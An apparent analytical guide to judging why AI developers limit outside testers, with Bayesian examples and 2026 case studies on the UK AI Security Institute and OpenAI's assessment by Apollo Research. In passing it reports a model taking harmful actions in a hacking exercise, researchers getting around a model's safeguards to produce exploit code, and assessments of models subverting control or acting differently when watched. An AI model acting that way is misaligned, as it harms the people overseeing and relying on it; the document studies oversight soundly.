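- Schedule: 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.27

The three products add up to 0.895. Dividing each by that total gives 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30, which are almost exactly the observer's starting probabilities. Silence favours the commercial motive over security by about 0.5 decibels, a smaller difference than I. J. Good thought people could judge.

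Silence can be much better evidence in other settings. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* repeats the example of feeling in a pocket for change. If you find none, there is probably none there, because you would have felt it. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, similarly conclude that textbook arguments from missing evidence are weak rather than unsound.

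*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) proposes that a person's silence is informative when they know the answer, want the audience to believe something in particular, and would face consequences for lying. If such a person doesn't make the claim that would suit them, they probably don't believe it. In an experiment, 325 people read about a politician who ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. They drew stronger conclusions from the silence when the politician was the finance minister instead of a junior member, and when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, instead of on the street. The experiment didn't check whether their conclusions were true.

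A developer's silence towards a journalist does not meet these conditions well. The press office may not know why the company refused, and even if it does, lawyers may have told it to say nothing. The company also risks little by giving a vague or false answer.

Now suppose a regulator asks the same company for its reason and can fine it for lying. A company with a real security reason would want to give it, so the chance of silence might be 0.2 if the motive is security, 0.7 if it is commercial and 0.6 if it is the schedule. The same calculation then gives these motives probabilities of 0.17, 0.45 and 0.38, so silence in this case would be evidence against a security motive.

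### Work through three better clues

In the hypothetical case, only a journalist has asked, so the observer can ignore the developer's silence and return to the starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The observer still has three other facts to consider.

The first piece of evidence is that the company gave the same access to business customers whose safeguards were weaker than the tester's. If the motive is security, the probability of this is 0.1, because a company afraid of theft would rarely allow it. If the motive is commercial, the probability is 0.5, because customers pay and are unlikely to publish criticism. If the motive is schedule, it is 0.4, because the company may have set up the customers' access before it became busy.

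The company also refused to let the tester work on its premises under supervision. If its motive were security, the chance of this refusal would be only 0.3, because on-site work would remove much of the risk of theft. If its motive were commercial or schedule-related, the chance would be 0.6, because a visitor would still learn secrets and take up engineers' time.

Finally, the limit was still in place three months after the model's release. The chance of this is 0.6 if the motive was security and 0.7 if it was commercial, since either concern can continue after launch. The chance is only 0.1 if the motive was the schedule.

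| Step | Security | Commercial | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Multiply by the chance that customers get access | × 0.1 = 0.04 | × 0.5 = 0.15 | × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| Divide by the total, 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Multiply the earlier products by the chance of an on-site refusal | × 0.3 = 0.012 | × 0.6 = 0.09 | × 0.6 = 0.072 |
| Divide by the total, 0.174 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
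| Multiply again by the chance that the limit lasts three months | × 0.6 = 0.0072 | × 0.7 = 0.063 | × 0.1 = 0.0072 |
| Divide by the total, 0.0774 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The last clue raises the probability of the commercial motive from 0.52 to 0.81, almost entirely by ruling out the schedule motive. It hardly distinguishes the commercial motive from the security motive, whose probability also rises slightly.

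The evidence behind the probability of 0.81 is weaker than that figure makes it sound. Together, the three clues are about 12 times as probable under the commercial motive as under the security motive. That is roughly 11 decibels of evidence, far short of the 30 that Fairfield and Charman treat as decisive.

### Change the assumptions

Another observer could reasonably start from different probabilities. Bennett suggests either giving every explanation the same starting probability or trying several sets to see how much the conclusion changes. With the same three clues, the results are:

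| Start: security, commercial, schedule | Result: security, commercial, schedule |
|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.09, 0.81, 0.09 |
| One third each | 0.07, 0.83, 0.10 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.06, 0.70, 0.24 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.38, 0.56, 0.06 |

The commercial motive is the most probable every time, though someone who began with strong confidence in security would end up close to undecided. Security would remain the most probable only if its starting probability were above about 0.85, with the rest split evenly between the commercial and schedule motives.

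Leaving out an explanation can do more damage than a poor starting probability, and careful work on the original three explanations would not reveal the omission. Suppose legal caution fits all three clues as well as commercial interest does, because the customers had already signed terms on liability and the tester had not. If the observer gives legal caution a starting probability of 0.1 and scales the others down to make room, legal caution ends at 0.23 and the commercial motive drops to 0.63.

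The calculation also assumes that, under each motive, learning one clue doesn't change the chance of the next. That may be wrong. Suppose the company's security team has received a warning about one of the tester's employees. It would then have no objection to giving the customers access but would refuse the tester even on site. This is unusual, but once we know that the customers got access, it becomes one of the more likely ways for security to be the motive. The chance of an on-site refusal under security should therefore rise, perhaps from 0.3 to 0.8. The final probability of security then more than doubles to 0.21, with 0.70 for commercial interest and 0.08 for the schedule.

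Repeated reports are a simpler case of dependence. The story about the customers favours a commercial motive over security by 5 to 1. Eleven websites copied the Financial Times story about o3. If eleven copied this one too, and a reader counted each copy as a new clue, the ratio would grow to nearly 49 million to 1. Fairfield and Charman counted statements by Chile's former president and a finance ministry official as one clue, because the two had presumably discussed the matter.

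They also recommend treating testimony as the fact that a particular source said something, and not as the thing the source said. Suppose the observer knows about the customers only because the tester mentioned them. If the tester is right nine times in ten on such matters, whichever answer is true, the chance of hearing the story under security is:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The probability of this evidence under the commercial motive is still 0.5, so the ratio falls from 5 to about 2.8, and the final probability of the commercial motive falls from 0.81 to 0.75. A tester who is angry about the refusal may be less reliable than this calculation assumes.

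Fairfield and Charman warn that numbers can make vague judgments look more precise than they are. The method is also laborious. Their full analysis of six clues about the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. For most access limits, a rough calculation with the two or three best clues is enough. Numbers are most useful when two people disagree, because the two can check whether they differ over the starting probabilities or over a particular clue, such as how often a company that feared theft would still give customers access.

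### When several motives contributed

The example has so far assumed a single motive, which is usually wrong. Zaks (2017) writes in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* that mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science. Bayes' rule can still handle mixed motives if the observer lists each mixture as a separate explanation. Bennett does this for a murder by considering four explanations: suspect A alone did it, suspect B alone did it, both did, or neither did.

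The observer should also work out how the motives combined, by asking whether the company would have set the same limit without each motive in turn. If the commercial motive alone would have led to the limit, and so would the security motive alone, then removing either one changes nothing. An observer who removes only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered, so the observer should also ask what would have happened without both. In other cases, neither motive was strong enough alone, and the company would not have set the limit if either had been absent.

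The two kinds of mixture lead to different predictions. If security alone was enough for a refusal, we would expect the company to have refused the customers too. If the refusal depended on both considerations, we would expect on-site work to have solved the problem by removing one of them. The next table starts each of five explanations at a probability of 0.2 and uses the same three clues.

| Explanation | Customers got access | On-site work refused | Limit lasted | Result |
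|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security alone | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Commercial interest alone | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Schedule alone | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Security and commercial interest, either one enough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.11 |
| Security and commercial interest, enough only together | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.23 |

Adding up the rows gives a probability of 0.89 that commercial interest played some part and 0.39 that security did. The figure for security is down from 0.6 at the start but much higher than the 0.09 in the single-motive version. An observer who concluded from the earlier table that security had nothing to do with the refusal would run a large risk of being wrong.

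Nobody can observe what the company would have done without one of its motives. Wang (2026) discusses this difficulty in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, using a study of the Second Chechen War. The study found that foreign fighters set up schools and training camps after they arrived and before the rebels adopted suicide bombing. The philosopher Runhardt objected that this sequence didn't show the camps had caused the bombing. Similarly, if the company receives a tester's request, meets with its security team and then refuses, that sequence doesn't show that the meeting led to the refusal.

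Runhardt's remedy is to look at similar cases in which the supposed cause was missing. For an access limit, that could be a case where the tester's work raised the same commercial worry but no security worry. Wang's partial solution is to look at the details of the outcome, since different causes tend to leave different features. If the company in the example also forbade the tester to publish a plain table of scores, fear of theft can't explain that ban, even if it fully explains why the company withheld the activations.

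Motives can also differ between departments. The security team may object to sending model activations off-site, the head of product may not want to spare an engineer for supervised visits, and the legal team may not want to set a precedent. When motives differ, the company has no single motive, so it is more useful to ask which departments could have blocked access on their own and which of those objected.

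If every department has a veto, one objection is enough to limit testing, and the limit will last until the tester has dealt with every objection. Because the tester hears from one department after another, the developer can seem to be inventing new excuses. If a single executive weighs the objections, several weak ones may together lead to a refusal that none would have justified alone.

The stated reason for a refusal often comes from whichever department the press office happened to ask, so a sincere objection from the security team can become the official explanation even when an executive had already decided to refuse for another reason. The same caution applies to changes to a tester's report. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff both had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a change that one group wanted might not reflect the other's concerns.

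### Choose the wording

The wording of a published finding should match the strength of the evidence, because most readers will see the finding but not the calculation. The scale below runs from the weakest wording to the strongest.

| Wording | When to use it | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "No reason was given" | The published documents of the developer, the tester and any government involved contain no reason | "Neither the developer nor the tester gave a reason for the ten-day limit." |
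| "The developer said" | There is a stated reason, but nobody has been able to test it | "The developer said that it withheld the activations for security reasons." |
| "Is consistent with" | The clues fit a motive, but fit another about as well | "The short test is consistent with a tight launch schedule, and also with a shortage of staff." |
| "Suggests" | One good clue, or several from the same source, favours a motive | "The access that customers received suggests that theft was not the developer's main concern." |
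| "Probably" | Several separate clues favour a motive, and reasonable changes to the assumptions don't alter the result | "The developer probably refused at least partly for commercial reasons." |
| "There is strong evidence" | Someone who took part in the decision, or a document from the time, gives the motive, and the other clues agree | "The head of product's email is strong evidence that the launch date determined the length of the test." |
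| "The record shows" | Several documents from before the refusal, by the people who made the decision, give the motive, and nothing contradicts them | "The record shows that the head of product refused the request because of the launch date, before anyone had consulted the security team." |

Even a finding at the last level could be wrong. Bennett points out that an explanation nobody thought of is always possible, and an executive may write an email with a future lawsuit in mind. Naming the document in the finding lets readers judge the evidence for themselves.

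How much evidence is enough depends on what somebody will do with the finding. A tester deciding whether to propose on-site work again can act on a finding worded with "suggests", because a wrong guess wastes only one email. A journalist about to accuse a company of lying needs much more evidence.

An observer should use the word "pretext" only at the top two levels. The word means that the stated reason played no real part, and failing one of the six tests seldom shows that.

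In the invented case, commercial interest very probably played a part, and this conclusion held under most changes to the assumptions. If the company had cited security, there would still be about a 39% chance that security had contributed. A fair finding would be: "The company cited security, but it probably also had a commercial reason for refusing."

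## Worked case: the UK institute and the models of September 2026

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the new models, and that the White House had asked both companies to wait. The article's web address contains the word "snub", and its subheading describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had "declined" to submit a model. A reader who saw only that wording would think the two companies had turned the institute away, and might look for a commercial motive.

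### The request and the replies

Politico broke the story on 24 September. The White House wanted the US government to test new models before the companies shared them with the institute. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official told Politico the aim was to ensure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies and this has been our policy".

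Politico relied on that official and on a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. This is good evidence that the White House made the request, because people in both governments acknowledged it.

The companies gave no explanation, and their silence is weak evidence about their motives. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and neither replied immediately to Reuters.

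On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep testing models before release. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change, while Narayan credited King Charles's recent AI summit (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). Narayan was "very confident" about future access, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

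The reversal came almost three weeks after the 22 September models were released, too late for any pre-release test. The institute could still test them after release, but it couldn't switch off their safeguards if it had only an ordinary customer's access.

### Mythos 5.1, three weeks earlier

Anthropic had already left the institute out once that month. On 1 September it launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says that Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the generally available Fable 5.1, with different safeguards. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. The Cabinet Office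 said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

That spring, the institute had tested the strongest models of both companies. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes how the institute compared their hacking abilities, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card lists the institute's tests of that model's cyber safeguards.

In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the institute while giving it to similar US organisations. Anthropic's own announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to "a broader set of domestic and international partners". On 30 June, Anthropic had used almost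 the same words about the older Mythos 5, which the government had just allowed it to restore to some US organisations. The repeated wording suggests that Mythos 5.1 came out under a similar arrangement, which could explain the institute's lack of access, though Anthropic did not write that the government had told it to leave out the institute.

The institute's testing of OpenAI's Astra in the same week complicates this explanation, since OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "critical". If the White House had already asked both companies to wait, US officials may have finished with Astra first. Alternatively, the request may have come later in September, or the government may have dealt with Anthropic separately at first.

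Anthropic may have had a security reason of its own, because Mythos 5 took most of the harmful actions in the institute's hacking exercise in July. It did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings on 4 August, four weeks before Mythos 5.1 launched. Anthropic could reasonably have hesitated to send the institute another model with relaxed safeguards.

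The dates fit a worry about containment fairly well. The institute announced on 1 October that it had tightened its testing environment, and news of the White House's reversal came ten days later. But the lobbying also explains the reversal, and neither the US official nor Anthropic, in its announcement, cited the July incident as a reason. An OpenAI model had also misbehaved in July, so the same worry should have made OpenAI at least a little cautious about Astra.

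### The restrictions of June 2026

The US government restricted access to both companies' models in June, so an observer in September had good reason to ask whether it had done so again.

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Americans lost access because of this practical problem, which the government had caused.

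The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. As one would expect if the concern was security, the controls began in response to a specific danger and ended after the company had dealt with it.

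But the danger may have been small. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but O'Brien reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar view after reviewing an analysis of the research. A rule about nationality was also a strange response, because the technique would work just as well for an American criminal. The government may have wanted to keep foreigners behind, or used export controls because they were the quickest legal tool it had.

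Citing security concerns, the cyber director's office and the White House's science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict an AI model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI complied, starting with roughly 20 customers, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". A company that complains in public about a restriction probably wouldn't have chosen it. However, OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that GPT-5.6 might carry unforeseen risks. The company might have released the model in stages anyway, but to customers it picked itself.

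### Who decided

The government's part in these four limits ranged from a binding order to a role that nobody has fully explained.

| Date in 2026 | Limit | The US government's part | The company's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | No foreign nationals may use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Binding export controls | Anthropic complied and disputed the danger |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol goes only to approved customers | Request | OpenAI complied and objected to the practice |
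| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 goes only to some US organisations | Worked with Anthropic on wider access; its part in the limit is unclear | Anthropic gave no reason for leaving out the institute |
| 24 September (date of report) | The UK institute waits until US officials have tested new models | Request | Neither company commented |

A company can refuse a request, so OpenAI and Anthropic also had a part in the September decision. In July, CNBC's sources claimed that the White House was now choosing who got the most advanced models. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official as saying that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

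In practice, refusing would have been risky. The companies had seen in June that the government could take a model off the market within days of its release. Both were exploring a stock market listing, and Anthropic was already suing the government after the Pentagon designated it a national security risk.

Without the request, OpenAI would probably have kept sharing its strongest models with the institute, as it had in the spring and at the start of September. Anthropic's likely choice is less clear, because it had already withheld Mythos 5.1, perhaps before the request. Still, the limit applied to two competitors at once and ended when officials changed their minds. Both facts fit a government instruction much better than a private motive at either company.

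Each company may have had a commercial reason to comply, such as staying on good terms with Washington before a stock market listing, but that is different from having a commercial reason to keep testers out. Better security at the institute or a stricter confidentiality agreement would not have removed the pressure from Washington, so Britain had to persuade the White House, which it did.

### Security, national advantage or habit

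The official's explanation combined several reasons, and each can be read in more than one way.

The accounts of the interview don't include the question that the official answered with "Because they're American companies." The answer sounds like a claim to national advantage, but if the reporter had asked why the White House should have any say over a British test, the official may only have meant that the companies come under American authority.

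The mention of existing policy suggests that officials may have applied it to these models out of habit, without considering the danger of each one. That would explain why the request covered the September models, but not why the policy existed.

The official also claimed that the policy covered "every new frontier model". If Axios was right that the GPT-5.6 request was the first of its kind, the policy was only about three months old. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that in early August the administration was still finalising its review process, and that it was unclear whether it would ever publish the details. Without a published policy, outsiders can't tell whether officials were following a rule or describing a recent practice as a rule.

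The most specific of the stated reasons, securing US systems first, is plausible. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, early access gives defenders time to repair them. British government testers are unlikely to attack American systems on purpose, but a leak or another accident like July's could do damage. This reason could justify making the institute wait before a launch, but hardly after the company has released the model to the public, because attackers can then use it too.

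The review process agreed in August also covered only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. If officials were worried about attacks on American systems, they should have worried at least as much about models that anyone can download and modify. They may have thought that open models were less capable, or that reviewing them would do little good when China also releases open models. Exempting open models is therefore only weak evidence against a security motive.

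Security and national advantage are also hard to separate here. If American defenders see a model first, the United States becomes safer and gains a head start on its allies. In June, a Commerce Department spokesman combined the two aims when he said the department had worked to "ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). He was speaking for a different department about a different limit, so his remark doesn't show what the cyber director's office wanted in September.

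Later requests could give better evidence. If officials ask allies to delay testing only for models with strong hacking abilities, and let them start as soon as US systems are patched, security is a good explanation. If allies must wait to test every model, even harmless ones, national advantage or habit becomes a more likely motive. The October reversal doesn't show which motive was at work, because officials may have decided that the security risk was small, found another way to reduce it, or given in to a close ally.

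### How the coverage misled readers

The first misleading headlines appeared on 9 and 10 September, after the Financial Times story about Mythos 5.1. Ruberry (2026) blamed the company in the headline, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, and Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, wrote of "Anthropic's decision to withhold" the model. Both relied on that story. Jones also wrote that the company had "bypassed" the institute, but included enough for a careful reader to doubt the headline by quoting the company's statement about working with the US government and reminding readers of the summer's export controls.

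On 25 September, Kelly's article correctly attributed the request to the White House but kept "declined" in the subheading. It quoted the official's remark about American companies without mentioning the aim of securing US systems, so readers could easily have concluded that the White House hadn't claimed a security reason. The article also stated that the institute "won't be granted access", although the White House had asked the companies to wait for a US review, not to refuse the institute permanently.

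Some of the October coverage made the opposite mistake. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called September's request a ban. The June export controls were close to a ban, because Anthropic had to obey them, but the companies chose to comply with the September request.

### What a careful finding would say

The public evidence supports a fairly firm finding about the White House request:

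In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until US officials had tested them. It reversed the request in October. A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and also cited the companies' nationality and existing policy. If OpenAI withheld models it would otherwise have shared, the request is probably the reason. Neither company commented.

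The finding attributes the security reason to the official without calling it a pretext, because the doubts about how well the reason fits the limit are too weak to support that charge. It also doesn't state that the institute missed all three models of 22 September, since the White House had asked for a delay and a quick US review could have left time for a British test.

Mythos 5.1 needs a separate and more cautious finding:

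Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release. Its announcement suggests that the US government influenced who received the model, but Anthropic did not say why it left out the institute.

Knowing the date of the White House request would improve this second finding most. If the cyber director's office had contacted Anthropic by 1 September, the request would probably explain Mythos 5.1 as well. If the office first made contact later that month, an observer would have to look for an earlier instruction or a reason of Anthropic's own, such as the July incident.

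## Worked case: how much access OpenAI gave Apollo Research in late 2026

Unlike the dispute over the UK institute, in which a government came between the developers and the tester, OpenAI's dispute with Apollo Research was between two parties that had already signed an agreement. OpenAI's chief executive had offered outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI later made a second, smaller promise. Apollo's complaint in December was mainly about the second promise. Apollo also said it had received a small fraction of an employee's access, which can make the dispute look like a simple breach of the first promise.

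### The pledge of 12 September

Sam Altman wrote on X on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. According to Constantin, evaluators were offered desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Details of the Hugging Face break-in had recently alarmed the field, and Anthropic had already made a similar pledge.

Ten days later OpenAI was vaguer, writing only that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work. The same day, Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts, published a longer document with a first hint of how OpenAI would divide the access. Constantin reports that OpenAI expected several assessors to take different parts of the work, according to their expertise.

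That is considerably less than an employee can do. An employee who notices something odd in a training run can ask the monitoring team about it, but an assessor assigned to one part can do so only if the contract allows it.

Outsiders had taken the companies' pledge more literally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, interpreted it as an offer of employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, and recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. On 29 September Apollo Research wrote that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, partly because many risks depend as much on a company's controls and procedures as on the model.

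### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. Apollo would send six people for four months. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims they were to assess, in two stages:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour, do not bring out subversion.
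- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

For the first stage, OpenAI offered Apollo "selected" public and unreleased models and training checkpoints. It also offered training data, test results, records of its interventions in training, its monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. Researchers would explain the material, and OpenAI would supply the computing power. The offer was broad, but OpenAI could decide how many models and checkpoints Apollo would see, because it offered only "selected" ones.

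OpenAI defined METR's first task more narrowly. METR would look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR could set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. Goodfire's findings were mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role resembled contract work.

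These terms already fell short of Altman's pledge. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo could talk freely only to employees OpenAI had approved in advance. If any other employee approached Apollo's team, the team had to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

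Apollo seems to have known this when it signed. It called the arrangement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, with "scoped rules of access". EconoTimes reports that Apollo had said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. So Apollo accepted less than Altman had offered, presumably because it thought a limited pilot was better than none.

OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz found that claim plausible. OpenAI may therefore have kept its commitments under the accord but broken Altman's pledge, which is a good reason to name the promise before saying whether a company kept it.

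### The complaint and the reply

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the "full scope" of the assessment as "one part of one model's training." *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo." Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence the company's decisions during the talks.

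If Meinke is right, the assessment had become much narrower than announced in November. One part of one model's training might be enough to examine the first claim for that model, but it would reveal little about whether any model had attempted subversion while OpenAI was using it internally, because the evidence for that is in the records of internal use.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Meinke described the full scope of access, and Chen described the initial access. OpenAI may have meant to start Apollo on one part of one model and add more later, while Apollo understood that it would get nothing more. In that case, Chen could object to the word "full" without disputing what Apollo had received so far. In the remarks Faisal quotes, Chen didn't say how many models Apollo could examine, although giving a number would have been the simplest way to correct Meinke.

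Both men were well placed to know the facts. Meinke's team was dealing with OpenAI directly, and Apollo took a risk by criticising a company it depends on for access. But Apollo also campaigns for deeper access, and a public complaint during negotiations puts pressure on the other side. Chen probably helped decide what OpenAI offered, which makes him a good source on its intentions, though he had an obvious interest in defending them.

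Nightingale sided with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal quotes, it wrote that OpenAI gave Apollo less access than it had announced in November, and that the announcement had already fallen short of Altman's promise. Anyone can use the published terms to check whether the announcement fell short of the promise. But whether Apollo got less than OpenAI announced depends on what OpenAI told Apollo in private, and Nightingale, which was not a party to the agreement, may have learned that from Apollo. Its memo may therefore not be independent evidence that OpenAI narrowed the access after the announcement.

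Nightingale also judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment." This expert opinion about what such a study needs is persuasive if Meinke described the scope correctly, but it isn't evidence about why OpenAI set that scope.

The press coverage adds little independent evidence, because EconoTimes and Faisal report the same statement by Meinke and the same criticism from Nightingale. Their details also need checking, since EconoTimes wrote on 4 December that evaluators from Transluce had "also worked inside OpenAI", but Transluce's six weeks were not due to start until early that month.

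### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI defended the access it gave Apollo more often than it explained the limits. These are its statements about that access from the announcement to the first week of December, as NPR, Mowshowitz and Faisal report them.

| When | Who | Statement | Does it explain the narrow access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | OpenAI's announcement | Assessors get access based on what each evaluation needs | Partly, though OpenAI has the final say on what is needed |
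| By 18 November | Lama Ahmad, on X | Assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for key safety claims | No, it disputes that the access is narrow |
| By 18 November | Gaby Raila, spokesperson | OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time, and embedded evaluations have no standards yet | Yes, as a reason to start small |
| By 18 November | OpenAI, to NPR | Assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and can get statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally | No, it describes a way around the limit |
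| Early December | Mark Chen | Meinke mischaracterised the initial access, and talks continue | No |
| Early December | Sarah Friar, chief financial officer, to Axios | OpenAI has acted on safety and not just talked about it | No |

None of these statements cites theft, trade secrets or a launch date. OpenAI did cite confidentiality for its right to redact reports, and Transluce's terms let it screen the embedded staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But it did not cite security to explain why Apollo would see so little.

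It would therefore be wrong to accuse OpenAI of a security pretext here.

OpenAI did cite the lack of standards, and the industry had not agreed on any. But OpenAI could have adopted existing proposals for the pilot, either the minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum had published in September or GovAI's proposals on seven design questions, including scope, duration and disclosure. The lack of standards also explains slow negotiations better than it explains narrow access, since two parties unsure how to handle redactions can still agree that the assessor may examine three models instead of one.

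### What Anthropic gave METR

Critics of OpenAI could point to its rival Anthropic, which had gone further. In mid-October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

Anthropic still limited what METR could publish, and redacted parts of METR's November assessment. An evaluator can evidently see a great deal and still give readers little they can check. Any ranking of the two companies would depend on whether it was based on what the evaluator saw or what the public could read.

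Abdullahi noted that the access raised questions about independent oversight and transparency. Gyges had already argued in September that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. Employee-level access doesn't answer that objection, because the company can withdraw it. Anthropic's other embedded evaluators, from Accenture, can be criticized for a different reason, which is that Anthropic pays them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

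Apollo's access at OpenAI and METR's at Anthropic involve different companies and different testers, so METR's access at each company is a better comparison. METR got employee-level access at one company and access to a single training run at the other. METR's security or competence can't easily explain that difference, so the remaining explanations are several possible differences between the companies.

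OpenAI may face a greater risk from a visitor with broad access, for example if its internal systems are less well separated. Outsiders have no good way to check this. Security reviews reported in December found that the two companies had about the same level of protection against hackers, so a large difference in risk is less likely.

The number of visitors may matter too. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations at once, and Apollo alone was to send six people. Each group needs secure machines, approved contacts and researchers with time to answer questions. A company that admits only one group can more easily give it broad access. The risk of an accidental leak also rises with the number of people who have such access.

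Timing is perhaps the best innocent explanation for the limits on Apollo's access. METR did not start with employee-level access at Anthropic, and its October review still ran under the older, narrower terms. So Anthropic widened METR's access in steps, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Transluce and OpenAI also plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, although they have not settled the details.

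Unfamiliarity is a weaker excuse for limiting Apollo's access, because Apollo and OpenAI had already worked together. They had studied how well OpenAI's training prevents scheming, how models behave when they notice that someone is watching, and how models come to favour whatever a grader rewards. But that work had not involved placing six Apollo employees inside the company for four months.

### Which motives fit

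The limits on staff contact and the scope of the assessment may have different causes, so judging them separately is safer.

Several motives could explain the approved contacts and the ban on Slack. Slack messages could contain training methods, launch plans, legal advice and complaints about colleagues, which a company could want to keep from outsiders for commercial, legal or privacy reasons even if it weren't worried about hackers. OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers in October over how they handled information, so it was clearly anxious about informal contact with outside groups that autumn. It could have feared leaks or criticism.

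Concern about theft is a poor explanation for the narrow scope. Apollo's staff were to work inside OpenAI, which made "a secure, on-site environment" one of the protocols for all the embedded assessments. GovAI argues that embedding evaluators lets a company give them deeper access under stronger security controls. Once OpenAI had such controls for one model, giving Apollo access to a second would add some risk, but hardly enough to justify leaving out most of the assessment.

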